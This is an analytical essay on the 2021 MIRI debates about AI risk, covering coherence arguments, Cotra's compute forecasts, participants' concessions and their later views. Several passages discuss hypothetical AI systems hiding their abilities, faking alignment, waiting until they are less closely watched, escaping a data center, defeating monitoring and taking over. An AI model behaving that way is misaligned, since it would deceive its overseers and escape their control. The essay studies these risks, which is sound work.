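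Later in the session, Yudkowsky made a fair complaint in return, that people demand advance predictions very selectively. He asked whether Ngo had demanded any from Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds", and noted that much of it explains why its theories shouldn't have to account even for the known pace of human evolution.

The October 4 session shows how easily the theory can accommodate a known fact. Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much slower science would be if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be surprised if such a civilization never built AGI. Ngo called it a strange coincidence that humans are so close to the minimum. Yudkowsky replied that humans are the species that barely manages science, because if less intelligence had been enough, people would have had this conversation earlier, with less intelligence. This explains well why humans are near some threshold,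 but Ngo pointed out that the threshold could be for civilization, since people improved spears and plows by tinkering, and tinkering would never have produced relativity.

### Thermodynamics, gravity and evocative metaphors

On September 14, Yudkowsky told Ngo that he was less certain of his position than a physicist is that a perpetual motion machine will fail. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would simply say that nobody can build the machine, and they wouldn't be having a debate. Since it wasn't, he said that things looked a certain way and that people should watch for a miracle. People often compare his position to thermodynamics, where a physicist knows that such a machine will fail without tracing every gear. Yudkowsky has since compared some hopes for safe AI to the efforts of inventors who make perpetual motion machines so complicated that they can no longer find the flaw.

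Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north and walks that way, with less confidence than someone holding a map but without constantly lamenting the lack of one. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky believed, so any weakness in the theory that implied they were lost was relevant. Soares felt the discussion was going in a circle and suggested that each paraphrase the other. Yudkowsky said this would be harder than usual because he found "epistemic helplessness" painful to type out, and they moved on without doing it.

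They continued in comments on the published log. Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newtonian gravity as the same kind of idea. Gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, a tool for organizing what one knows, so people don't judge it by discoveries of that kind. On this view, Ngo should ask how we know that a real AI will resemble the abstraction, rather than whether the abstraction is impressive.

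Ngo answered that he first had to ask whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. His example was the investor George Soros, who has a theory of "reflexivity" about how beliefs and markets affect each other. If Soros says that his theory predicts some event, an outsider can't tell whether the prediction follows from it. Ngo felt the same when Yudkowsky said what consequentialism predicts. He would have preferred a full explanation, but since Yudkowsky found that so hard to give, he asked for impressive advance predictions instead, to tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". This request is more precise than the one he made in September. It also answers the point about probability theory, because mathematicians have defined probability so clearly that anyone can check what follows from it.

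One reader proposed the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A. If the round trip burns energy, the cell should suppress one of the two reactions. The reader's version of utility theory extends this to the whole metabolism, so biologists should be able to assign a value to every substance in the cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. If they find an exception, they should also find a benefit they had overlooked, and the reader said that finding none would be a very big strike against the theory. Ngo called this a very useful example. It makes the theory testable, but a success would show that natural selection eliminates waste in cells and would not directly show how a trained network makes plans.

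Another reader pointed to reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari-playing programs. In its central equation, the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the expected value of whatever the best action leads to. Programs that repeatedly adjust their estimates to fit this equation learn to play very well. Ngo found the example helpful but wanted more time to judge it. Yudkowsky had already said in the session that counting such algorithms as predictions seemed too easy to him, and that they didn't show whether the same structure appears inside an AGI.

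### Draining an agent's money

Yudkowsky thought Ngo would need to do homework to understand utility properly. He proposed taking a few dozen agents whose choices allegedly can't fit expected utility and working out, for each one, how to take its money or offer it money it would turn down. This is the idea behind coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent must either act as if it maximizes expected utility or waste resources.

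The simplest case involves circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap its fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $100.

1. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and $1. The agent accepts and has $99.
2. The trader offers a banana for the cherry and $1. The agent has $98.
3. The trader offers the original apple for the banana and $1. The agent has $97.

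The agent is back where it started, but with $3 less. After 33 rounds it has an apple and $1. No set of utilities describes these preferences, because the apple would have to be worth more than the banana, the banana more than the cherry, and the cherry more than the apple.

Yudkowsky said that probabilities arise for the same reason. Suppose an agent pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It has spent $1.20 and will certainly get back $1. To avoid losses like this, its probabilities for rain and no rain have to add up to 100%.

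Training that rewards an AI for results should gradually remove such waste, so Yudkowsky concludes that very capable systems will come close to maximizing expected utility. The argument doesn't establish what these systems will value, so it supports his warnings only together with his reasons for thinking that training will instill the wrong goals.

### What the money pump leaves open

Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money out of honor. Yudkowsky replied that an observer may be able to see honor as helping the agent reach a goal, even if the agent never thinks of it that way. Ngo objected that people often don't experience their principles like this, for instance when they refuse to kill. Yudkowsky answered that such people fail to see their own consequentialism.

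This reply protects the theory but makes it less informative. If observers can decide afterwards what an agent was aiming for, almost any behavior can count as maximizing something. Shah had made this point in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. Even the fruit trader's victim is consistent if it enjoys trading and considers each swap worth a dollar. Coherence is alarming only if the AI's utility depends on the state of the world and more power would help the AI increase that utility. That may well be true of systems that people train to achieve things, but the reason to expect it is their training, and the money pump argument adds little.

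The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The mathematical results people cite assume that an agent has complete preferences, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent and still avoid losing money.

Imagine that someone can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Oslo. Adding $100 to the Rome job doesn't settle it, although they prefer Rome with $100 to Rome without it. If they were exactly indifferent between the jobs, the $100 would have decided it. Now suppose they hold the offer of Rome with $100. They might swap it for Oslo, since they don't prefer either, and later swap Oslo for Rome without the money, losing $100.

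Thornley answers that such an agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up Rome with $100, it refuses Rome without the money. It never ends up with something it likes less than an option it could have kept, yet it has no utility function that ranks the two cities. So an agent can avoid this kind of loss without maximizing expected utility.

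John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such an agent would often gain by completing its preferences. They treat it as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose one member cares about speed and the other about savings, and that one of two offers will arrive tomorrow with equal probability:

| Offer | Change in speed | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|
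| X | +3 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | +3 |

If the members wait, one of them will veto whichever offer comes. If they agree today to accept either, each can expect to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. After the agreement, the committee acts as if it were maximizing the sum of speed and savings. Yudkowsky also anticipated this kind of loss in his homework, which included agents that pass up money as well as agents that lose it.

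The reply shows that a capable agent may have a reason to become more like an expected utility maximizer, assuming it can foresee the offers, can bind itself, and regards a missed gain as something to fix. Given Thornley's result, the argument still doesn't show that a capable agent must be one. This matters for corrigibility because Soares had appealed to the mathematics of coherent preferences when he called corrigibility unnatural to ask for. Thornley has since proposed training agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they wouldn't give anything up to prevent or cause shutdown. Experiments can help answer whether training can produce such an agent and whether it would stay that way.

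### How Cotra estimated the date

The dispute over biological anchors also arose from a lack of evidence. Nobody had built transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution, so nobody knew how much computation it takes to train. Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, starts with quantities from biology. It uses them to estimate how much computation the training would need with 2020 methods, and then estimates when somebody will be able to afford it.

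Her main method imagines a neural network about as powerful as a brain. On October 4, Yudkowsky summarized its numbers for Ngo as 3 × 10^14 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), 10^16 operations per step and 10^13 training steps. The number of steps comes from the observed relationship between a network's size and the amount of data it needs. If each step covers one second of experience, the training takes:

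10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 operations

But the network may need to act for longer before anyone can tell how well it did. Cotra calls this period the horizon. A horizon of 1,000 seconds makes the training a thousand times as expensive. She also considers the computation in a human childhood and youth, in the evolution of all our ancestors, and in training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She gives each approach a weight:

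| Anchor | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10^29 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Network, horizon up to 12 days | 10^32 to 10^35 | 30% |
| Network, horizon up to 32 years | 10^35 to 10^38 | 15% |
| One human lifetime | about 10^24 before adjustment | 5% |
| Genome | between the extremes | 10% |
| Evolution | about 10^41 | 10% |

The ranges for the three networks follow from the rounded figures above. The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

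The requirement falls over time as methods improve, while the computation people can buy increases. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the computation available per dollar would double about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of the largest economy's output. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, the three trends together give:

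growth per year = 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.5

At that rate, a millionfold gap closes in about 15 years. Cotra averaged over all the anchors and got a median date of around 2050.

### "The Trick That Never Works"

Yudkowsky rejected the brain as a starting point. He told Ngo that people can see that a human's energy consumption is a poor guide to a machine's because they know many details of how each one uses energy, and those details have almost nothing in common. He thought Cotra was matching "an unknown key to an unknown lock", and that anyone who knew how the first AGI would use computation would see that the brain is just as poor a guide to it.

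His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* develops this through imaginary conversations with forecasters of different periods. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in 1988 and predicted human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the computation needed depends on the algorithm, and that biology can't be used to predict which algorithm people will find. He also cites Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years in the future. Cotra's 2020 estimate fits the joke exactly, while Moravec's 22 years fit it less well. A match with the joke is a reason to suspect a forecast, but it doesn't show where the calculation goes wrong.

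Ngo was confused by the claim that more knowledge would move him in a predictable direction, since learning more about human evolution had moved him away from Yudkowsky's view. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would take off suddenly because humans had. When he looked into how humans evolved, he concluded that a sharp change in culture partly explained their sudden takeoff, and that AI would not go through such a change because it trains on human culture from the start.

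Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages humans lacked, since people can run more of it and connect the copies. Ngo said this argument, too, had weakened when he looked at the details, because it was hard to make existing networks use more computation after training. Yudkowsky suggested this difficulty was a reason for researchers to invent better designs. By then they were arguing about particular facts, and the general claim that more knowledge leads one way had not helped settle any of them.

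Yudkowsky had more specific reasons that he didn't share. He said he had ideas about how to reach AGI other than by making networks larger, which led him to a different estimate of the cost. He kept them private because publishing them could bring the danger closer if they were right, and they would make a bad argument if they were wrong. He had similarly told Ngo in September that he preferred not to argue "convincingly but wrongly". His silence is understandable if the ideas are good, but Ngo couldn't check them, so he had no reason to give them much more weight than he already gave Yudkowsky's judgment.

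### A soft upper bound

Karnofsky answered in December 2021 that he valued the report mainly as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. If 2020-style training would produce transformative AI at some enormous scale, then it should arrive by roughly the time people can afford that scale. A better algorithm could bring the date forward, and the report doesn't need to predict which one. On this reading, much of what Yudkowsky says about future insights is a reason to expect transformative AI earlier than the report does, which is consistent with the bound.

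This is a good defense of the larger anchors, because evolution did produce general intelligence and 10^41 operations is a generous allowance for repeating it. But it doesn't justify 2050 as a median, because someone who treats that date as an upper bound should put more than half of their probability before it. The bound is also uncertain, because it assumes that training a network with more computation can substitute for whatever evolution and brains do, which Yudkowsky doubted.

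In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra revised her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. One reason was that she had settled on a more specific and somewhat lower bar, AI that can automate AI research, which might soon lead to everything else. She had also come to think that short training horizons might be enough, and had seen deep learning continue to improve without any major failure to scale, sometimes faster than she expected. In late 2023, in a discussion with the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for a somewhat different event, AI able to do 99% of remote jobs.

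These changes all kept the basic idea of estimating computation but revised Cotra's inputs. They moved the date earlier, as one would expect if the original estimate was closer to an upper bound than a median. Yudkowsky can also claim some support, because what Cotra learned about short horizons and automated research came from watching AI and could not have come from further study of the brain.

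The assumption about algorithms has fared worst. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. With that figure in place of two and a half years, and everything else unchanged, the growth per year becomes:

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(12/8) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 5.3

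The million-fold gap then closes in about eight years instead of 15. The estimate ranges from five to 14 months, and it measures progress in predicting text, which may not match progress in the abilities Cotra had in mind. Even so, this one correction, to a number that has nothing to do with biology, moves her date by about seven years, while a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power would move it by two or three years at her original growth rate.

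### What would have counted as a refutation

In both exchanges, Ngo tried to find out what Yudkowsky's theory rules out. On September 14 he asked Yudkowsky for the least impressive technology that could not appear before AGI kills everyone. Yudkowsky named an AI-designed system that makes two strawberries identical down to the cellular level and puts them on a plate. He thought designing it would require inventing a whole branch of engineering in an area where researchers can't run many detailed simulations with little compute. If an AI did this safely, Yudkowsky would clearly be wrong, and Ngo agreed that the bar seemed reasonable. But the bar is so high that it could provide no evidence for most of the years before AGI.

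On October 4 Yudkowsky added two results that would make him say "What?" about as strongly. One was that keeping up with the most advanced human mathematics is harder than developing nanotechnology. The other was that an AI could build nanotechnology through trillions of thoughts, each too shallow to notice that humans exist. The second is close to what Ngo hoped for, so they really disagreed here, though the disagreement would also take a long time to resolve.

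Yudkowsky was much less definite about the period that Ngo cared about most. Soares suggested that Yudkowsky's model confidently ruled out a long stage of half-capable AI between the shallow systems of 2021 and the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky replied that his model allowed this, and that he wouldn't get to "yell at reality" if it happened. On November 14 he added that he had understated his confidence. He said he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which systems that could dramatically raise world output were available and people used them for that.

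He revised another forecast in the opposite direction. In September he said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialized. In November he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". Waymo now sells driverless rides to the public in several American cities, so the original forecast was wrong. The revised version counts much less against him, because he had only said that the opposite wouldn't surprise him. The same day, he said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation. Companies now sell those, but this counts only a little in his favor for the same reason.

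Ngo was clearer about what he wanted from Yudkowsky than about what would prove his own view wrong. He had predicted that narrow AI would do science better than people of low ability before anyone built AGI, so he would have been wrong if AGI had come first. He said his model didn't strongly constrain how governments and companies would respond. The discussion of nanotechnology on October 4 moved him a little toward Yudkowsky, but he couldn't tell how much of that came from the argument and how much from a general intuition that "intelligence is magic".

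## What each participant conceded, and where each stood afterwards

The logs contain about a dozen concessions, including Ngo's small shift on nanotechnology, and each of the four main speakers made at least one.

| Date in 2021 | Who | What he granted | How large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 5 | Yudkowsky | Evolution pushed humans towards generality and goal-seeking in ways that AI training need not | Full agreement |
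| Sep 5 | Ngo | Humans want power for other reasons besides having evolved to seek it | Partial |
| Sep 14 | Yudkowsky | He missed something in 2008 when he stressed self-improvement | Partial; he kept the theory |
| Sep 20–21 | Yudkowsky | His model doesn't need a major change between chimpanzees and humans in the way it needs earlier ones | Substantial |
| Sep 21 | Christiano | AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend | Up from five or six years |
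| Sep 24 | Christiano | The transformer beat his limit for a single clever idea | 10 to 100 times, against a limit of four |
| Sep 25 | Ngo | The politics of AI looks too hard to justify his initial optimism | Higher risk, no figure |
| After Sep 25 | Yudkowsky | Governments might be able to lock up AI chips | First World War effort instead of Second |
| Oct 4 | Ngo | General intelligence may bring a sharp break | A little; he also came to expect AGI later |
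| Nov 6–7 | Shah | He had been using "corrigibility" in a different sense | Full, but about a word |
| Nov 26 | Yudkowsky | Christiano's view did better on the Atari paper | Small |

Only Ngo's concession of September 25 changed anyone's estimate of the overall danger, and it moved him towards Yudkowsky. The debate contributed to this change by prompting him to compare AI policies with past political efforts. Most of the other concessions concern takeoff speed, human evolution or someone's forecasting record.

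Ngo and Yudkowsky also agreed that theorem-proving is one of the safer tasks to give a powerful AI, though neither had to concede anything to agree on this. Fifty minutes into their first session, Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's point about the genomic bottleneck. About forty minutes later, he used it to explain why a theorem-prover might become very skilled before it could take over the world. He then added that every profitable task, and every task he could think of that would save the world, looked much more dangerous.

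He explained that morning why such concessions cost him little. When Ngo gave way on the human desire for power, Yudkowsky answered that eliminating five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Suppose there are five problems that people have a 50% chance of avoiding and two that they have a 5% chance of avoiding, all independent:

chance of survival with all seven = 0.5^5 × 0.05^2 ≈ 0.008%

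chance of survival with the two hard ones = 0.05^2 = 0.25%

Winning five arguments has made survival 32 times as likely, but the chance of catastrophe is still 99.75%. Ngo could therefore be right about a lot without visibly changing Yudkowsky's conclusion, so counting concessions is a poor way to measure how much anyone's views moved.

When participants revised an estimate, it was often because someone had looked something up. Christiano found the figures for Go ratings and for the transformer, and he doubled his Olympiad forecast after reading old contest papers. Shulman's facts about the chip supply chain shifted Yudkowsky's view. In the first session, Yudkowsky started to say that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without learning to find the area of a rectangle of that size, but then admitted that Codex had shown the two abilities to be very close. The participants spent far more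 time arguing about deep problem-solving patterns, but those arguments led to few comparable revisions.

### What people said they had learned

At MIRI's public question session in March 2022, one reader asked what the conversations had been for. The reader said that nearly everyone involved seemed to put the chance of catastrophe above 5%, and that this was already reason enough to work on preventing it.

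Shah replied that he had wanted to acquire the model of the world behind Yudkowsky's probability, not to change his own probability. Coming to believe a new model of that kind would probably have been worth more than a year of his other work, because Yudkowsky's model implies that Shah's research is useless. He had thought there was some chance of this, but it didn't happen. He also couldn't name any particular change in his views, though he said he was bad at noticing such changes. But he was confident that he would now do significantly better at Yudkowsky's "ideological Turing test", which means stating someone's view so well that its supporters take you for one of them.

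Nobody ran the test, but Soares had called Shah's statement of MIRI's view "passable" in November, which is some confirmation. Shah had learned to describe the view more accurately without finding it more convincing. Elsewhere in the session, according to the comments MIRI collected, he said he did not think Yudkowsky's model was "tracking reality as well as mine".

Christiano said he had joined the discussion because he felt Yudkowsky was overselling a way of thinking about the future, and he still felt so afterwards. A questioner quoted Ngo's view that further debate would probably run into the same disagreements. Ngo thought it would be more productive for someone to learn to think within Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to rederive its conclusions, then explain them so that people had something specific to disagree about.

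The two sides were closer on what failure would look like than the debates suggest. Asked what happens when an alignment method stops working in more capable systems, Christiano said that such methods typically work until the AI can overpower or outwit the people overseeing it, after which training no longer constrains its behavior. He was skeptical of near misses in which the AI has absorbed most of human values, and thought the most likely result of such a failure was a universe with little connection to anything people care about. Yudkowsky's view was much the same, but the two disagreed about how likely the failure is.

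Shah estimated a roughly 95% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, would come only after developers release the system. A misaligned AI waiting for an opportunity would have more of them after release, because people would probably watch it less closely than during training and it would do more than 99% of its lifetime processing then. Developers would therefore have a chance to catch the problem before release, but only if they test for it.

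Yudkowsky sounded gloomier than he had in September, when he insisted that people could still change course. When a student asked how to enter the field so late, he replied that it was no longer clear what would make a difference. Another reader asked about his old proposal for what an aligned AI should aim at, and his reply included the words "If there were any possibility of surviving the first AGI built". Yudkowsky didn't give a probability himself, but Matthew Gray, who was trying to explain Yudkowsky's thinking to the others, guessed that he gave AI a 0.03–3% chance of turning out well.

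### Nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect a lethal outcome. Christiano replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the most complete record of where the two stood after the conversations.

The agreements are substantial. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, and that this may look like an abrupt coup. He expects the world to become unrecognizable at most years after AI starts having a large impact, with a real chance that it takes only months. He also thinks an AI will learn an accurate model of its environment more robustly than it will learn to be nice. This is close to Soares's claim about capability and alignment, so Christiano's optimism can't depend on rejecting that claim.

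Most of these are views he seems to have held all along. He describes changing his mind in only one of the 19. In 2019 he thought humanity had a 50–50 chance of rising to a challenge of this kind, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence. Among the disagreements, he says five years of progress in language models had brought him to about 50–50 on whether imitating human thought will be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives. Neither change came from arguing with Yudkowsky. He wrote that he still thought Yudkowsky was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" about sharp jumps in capability, which they had debated for weeks.

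Christiano's first disagreement is about the phrase that had also troubled Shah. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something about it from experiments and failures before then. He thinks the lack of natural feedback makes the scientific problem only somewhat harder, but makes the problem much harder for institutions, since companies can sell valuable products without solving it.

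He also answered Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that hides its abilities until it can win. He argued that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, so training selects against any system that holds back. By the time an AI can invent nanotechnology, other AIs will have openly done something slightly less impressive. This reply is good for abilities that people reward, but weaker for abilities that nobody tests, such as escaping from a data center.

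*AGI Ruin* argues that people won't see many problems in advance, because an AI that pretends to be aligned will conceal them. Christiano thought this made little difference to the overall odds of survival. He reasoned that researchers can study this pretence in current systems, and will either fail to solve it and die of that problem, or solve it and be able to study the others.

Some of the disagreements concern evidence that Yudkowsky had relied on in the conversations:

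- MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility says little about whether corrigibility is possible, since MIRI would also fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely.
- Animal breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection is. Christiano thinks that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely have both traits, at least up to the present range of human ability.
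- People can check an AI's contributions to alignment research, because in nearly every field it is much easier to verify a good idea than to produce one.

The breeding analogy counts against the claim that training can't produce good motives at all. It is less useful for a mind far more capable than its breeders, and Christiano himself says the process might break down somewhere above current human abilities, though perhaps very far above.

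He criticized pivotal acts most harshly. He argued that a laboratory powerful enough to shut down everyone else's computers could dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought that getting the same restrictions through ordinary politics would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky considered humanity's survival to be.

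His summary was that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but asserts conclusions far stronger than his arguments support. He also doubted that Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for the people who disagree with him. If he and Shah are both right, only one side had come to understand the other better. One might have feared this in September, when Ngo ended up writing both halves of the summary.

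Some views also shifted in the replies to the post. Christiano withdrew a claim that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete while still subhuman in many ways, after a commenter pointed out that this would require very broad abilities. Another reader told Yudkowsky that *AGI Ruin* had made him more optimistic. The reader had expected it to reveal serious obstacles he hadn't thought of, and was relieved to find none.

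### Christiano's numbers

In 2023 Christiano published a set of probabilities, partly because people had misinterpreted figures he gave on a podcast.

| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by AI that this AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from takeover, 9% from other causes, such as war |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other deaths, 15% other mistakes |

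In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano discussed a risk of about 10% and noted that this was lower than the figure many people worried about AI would give. The 10% was for a narrower kind of failure than some of his later estimates, and the closest of those is probably the 15%. Going from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Christiano also warned that on different days he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question. The odds at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of four, so any effect the conversations had on his probability is smaller than this day-to-day variation.

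Christiano thought there was about a 50% chance that human-built AI would take over if nobody made any effort to prevent it. A reader put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if governance failed, which means odds of at least 19 to 1, compared with Christiano's even odds. Christiano called this a real disagreement. He said he had very little idea how serious the problem would turn out to be, and that arguments for takeover as a very strong default had so far not persuaded him. He had just as little sympathy for people who were confident the problem would be easy. Ngo had taken much the same position at the start of the first conversation.

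### Ngo and Shah

Ngo replied that he strongly agreed with Christiano's list. He wrote that Yudkowsky was not doing the kind of reasoning that could justify his confidence. In their debate, Yudkowsky had often said he found his ideas hard to explain. Ngo now counted this against him, because someone who understood the ideas well enough to be so sure of them should have found them easier to explain. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since an expert can have sound judgment that is hard to put into words. Ngo allowed for this, crediting Yudkowsky with excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress. He advised people who shared those intuitions to work them out in toy models instead of defending them at a high level.

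He then did some of this himself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), written with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, argues that AGI trained much like current models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire goals that reach beyond its training, and seek power to achieve them. The paper describes the danger in terms of training methods familiar to machine learning researchers. In September 2021 Ngo had expected most of the risk to come from open-ended reinforcement learning, which he considered a long way off, so the paper suggests that he had become somewhat more worried about ordinary training.

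Shah's view seems to have changed least. In March 2022 he said that the probability of catastrophe depends mainly on how strong people's oversight has to be before an AI does what they intend, and on whether the companies training powerful systems have oversight that strong. He thought disagreements about how intelligence works mattered far more than disagreements about how sensibly civilization behaves. In 2025 he was the lead author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which assumes that capability will not make large jumps relative to the resources that go into it. Under its plan, developers try to train an aligned model, and they also monitor and restrict the model in case the training failed. The monitoring and restrictions are a precaution against the outcome Yudkowsky expects, but they can only help if the model is not yet able to defeat the monitoring.

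### From a pivotal act to a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares changed their strategy much more than their forecast. In 2021 Yudkowsky had little hope for government monitoring and looked for a pivotal act instead. In March 2023 he called in an essay in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In January 2024 MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would now put policy and public communication first.

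Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they ask governments to stop the work by international agreement. The title's forecast is conditional on people going ahead and doesn't include the chance that they will.

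This brought them closer to Christiano on one practical question. He had argued in June 2022 that ordinary policy was a more promising route to restrictions than a laboratory with overwhelming power, and within a year Yudkowsky was campaigning for governments to impose them. But the timing suggests that the public alarm after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 mattered more than Christiano's argument, because politicians had become willing to listen.

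| Person | View in 2021 | Later view | Stated reason for any change | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Humanity is far off course; an early AGI must perform a pivotal act | 2025: superintelligence built with today's methods kills everyone; governments must stop it | Alignment research is too slow | New evidence |
| Soares | 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070 | 2025: the same as Yudkowsky | The same | New evidence |
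| Christiano | Takeoff is probably gradual; misalignment is a serious risk | 2023: 22% for AI takeover | COVID lowered his trust in society's response; no reason given for the 22% | New evidence in part |
| Ngo | Hopeful at first, more worried by September 25 | 2022: current training methods could produce dangerous goals; Yudkowsky's confidence is unjustified | The size of the political task, for the change in 2021 | The conversations |
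| Shah | A good enough outcome without much effort is "non-trivially probable" | 2025: train for alignment, and guard against failure | None | Neither |

### How close they came

The only figures available, Soares's 77% and Christiano's 22%, differ by a factor of about 12 in odds, though they are answers to somewhat different questions. Nothing suggests that the conversations narrowed the gap. Ngo moved towards Yudkowsky's view of the risk but never said by how much, and Yudkowsky himself appears to have become more pessimistic, or at least more open about his pessimism. Cotra moved her forecast dates earlier, mostly because of how AI was developing.

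They did better at finding cruxes. Shah and Christiano separately arrived at the same one, which was how much people can learn from weaker systems before they depend on a stronger one. A contributor to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, written later for LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, suggested a version that also covers takeoff, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research on its own, then jumps to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it. The remaining question is how hard it would be to stop at a system that can do research but is not yet much more capable than people. If people can stop there, Ngo's plan of using AI for alignment research has time to work.

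Christiano and Yudkowsky still had few agreed tests of their views. In his June 2022 post, Christiano repeated his offer to make predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought would show the value of his intuitions. He was also willing to choose questions at random, and expected Yudkowsky to do slightly worse on them. He argued that if the previous 20 years had provided much evidence for Yudkowsky's way of thinking, it ought to produce better forecasts than other people's, and that if it did not, readers should doubt the evidence was so strong. The Olympiad bet was already running, but Yudkowsky had not derived his 16% estimate from his theory of intelligence, so winning would be only weak evidence for the theory.

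## Why the arguments did not produce agreement: priors, vocabulary or models of generalization

There are three obvious explanations for why the participants moved so little. They may have used words differently and argued past each other. They may have started from different priors. Or they may have had different models of generalization, meaning different beliefs about how far the things an AI learns in training spread to other tasks. Each explanation makes a prediction that a reader can check against the logs:

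| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | When one side accepts the other's paraphrase, the disagreement shrinks |
| Priors | Both sides agree on what each fact is evidence for, but start from different probabilities |
| Models of generalization | People disagree mostly where they have to predict what training on one task does to performance on another |

### Words that misled

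The best evidence for the vocabulary explanation is the word "miracle". On September 14 Ngo and Yudkowsky discovered that Ngo took it to mean an event of negligible probability, while Yudkowsky meant a surprise worth preparing for. Ngo then said he was significantly less confident about how much they disagreed, at least about how AI thinks. But about two minutes later Yudkowsky suggested that his model ruled out something that Ngo's allowed. Ngo thought this was partly right, and said he saw a broad range of ways in which Yudkowsky might be wrong about consequentialism. At the end of the session Ngo felt he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views, but he had not changed his mind much.

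"Consequentialism" caused more trouble. Ngo treated it as a property of minds, which is why he asked where in a cat's brain it was. Soares noticed the difference and explained in his September 12 notes that Yudkowsky was talking about plans. Soares imagined a written plan for founding a company that would succeed almost every time someone followed it, because it included methods for finding rivals' psychological weak points and responding to whatever they did. He wrote that such a plan is in a sense scary "regardless of its source".

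This clarification may have contributed to Shah's mistake in November about plans that are dangerous no matter who writes them. On November 8, in a follow-up to the last log (Shah and Yudkowsky), Shah wrote that he now took the claim to be that reading a plan before carrying it out adds no safety, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose a plan that looks convincing. He could stop objecting to a claim nobody had made, but he still wanted to know why the planner would be misaligned.

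Other words caused smaller misunderstandings. Ngo recalled that he kept saying "so you think X is impossible", and Yudkowsky kept answering that it was possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that it was hard to do correctly on a first try when failure kills you. Shah's former colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had adopted separate labels for MIRI's and Christiano's senses of "corrigibility", but Shah forgot to use them, which led to the long detour in his first session with Yudkowsky. When Yudkowsky looked at Christiano's definition that evening, he thought it was close to his own.

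### Paraphrases that changed little

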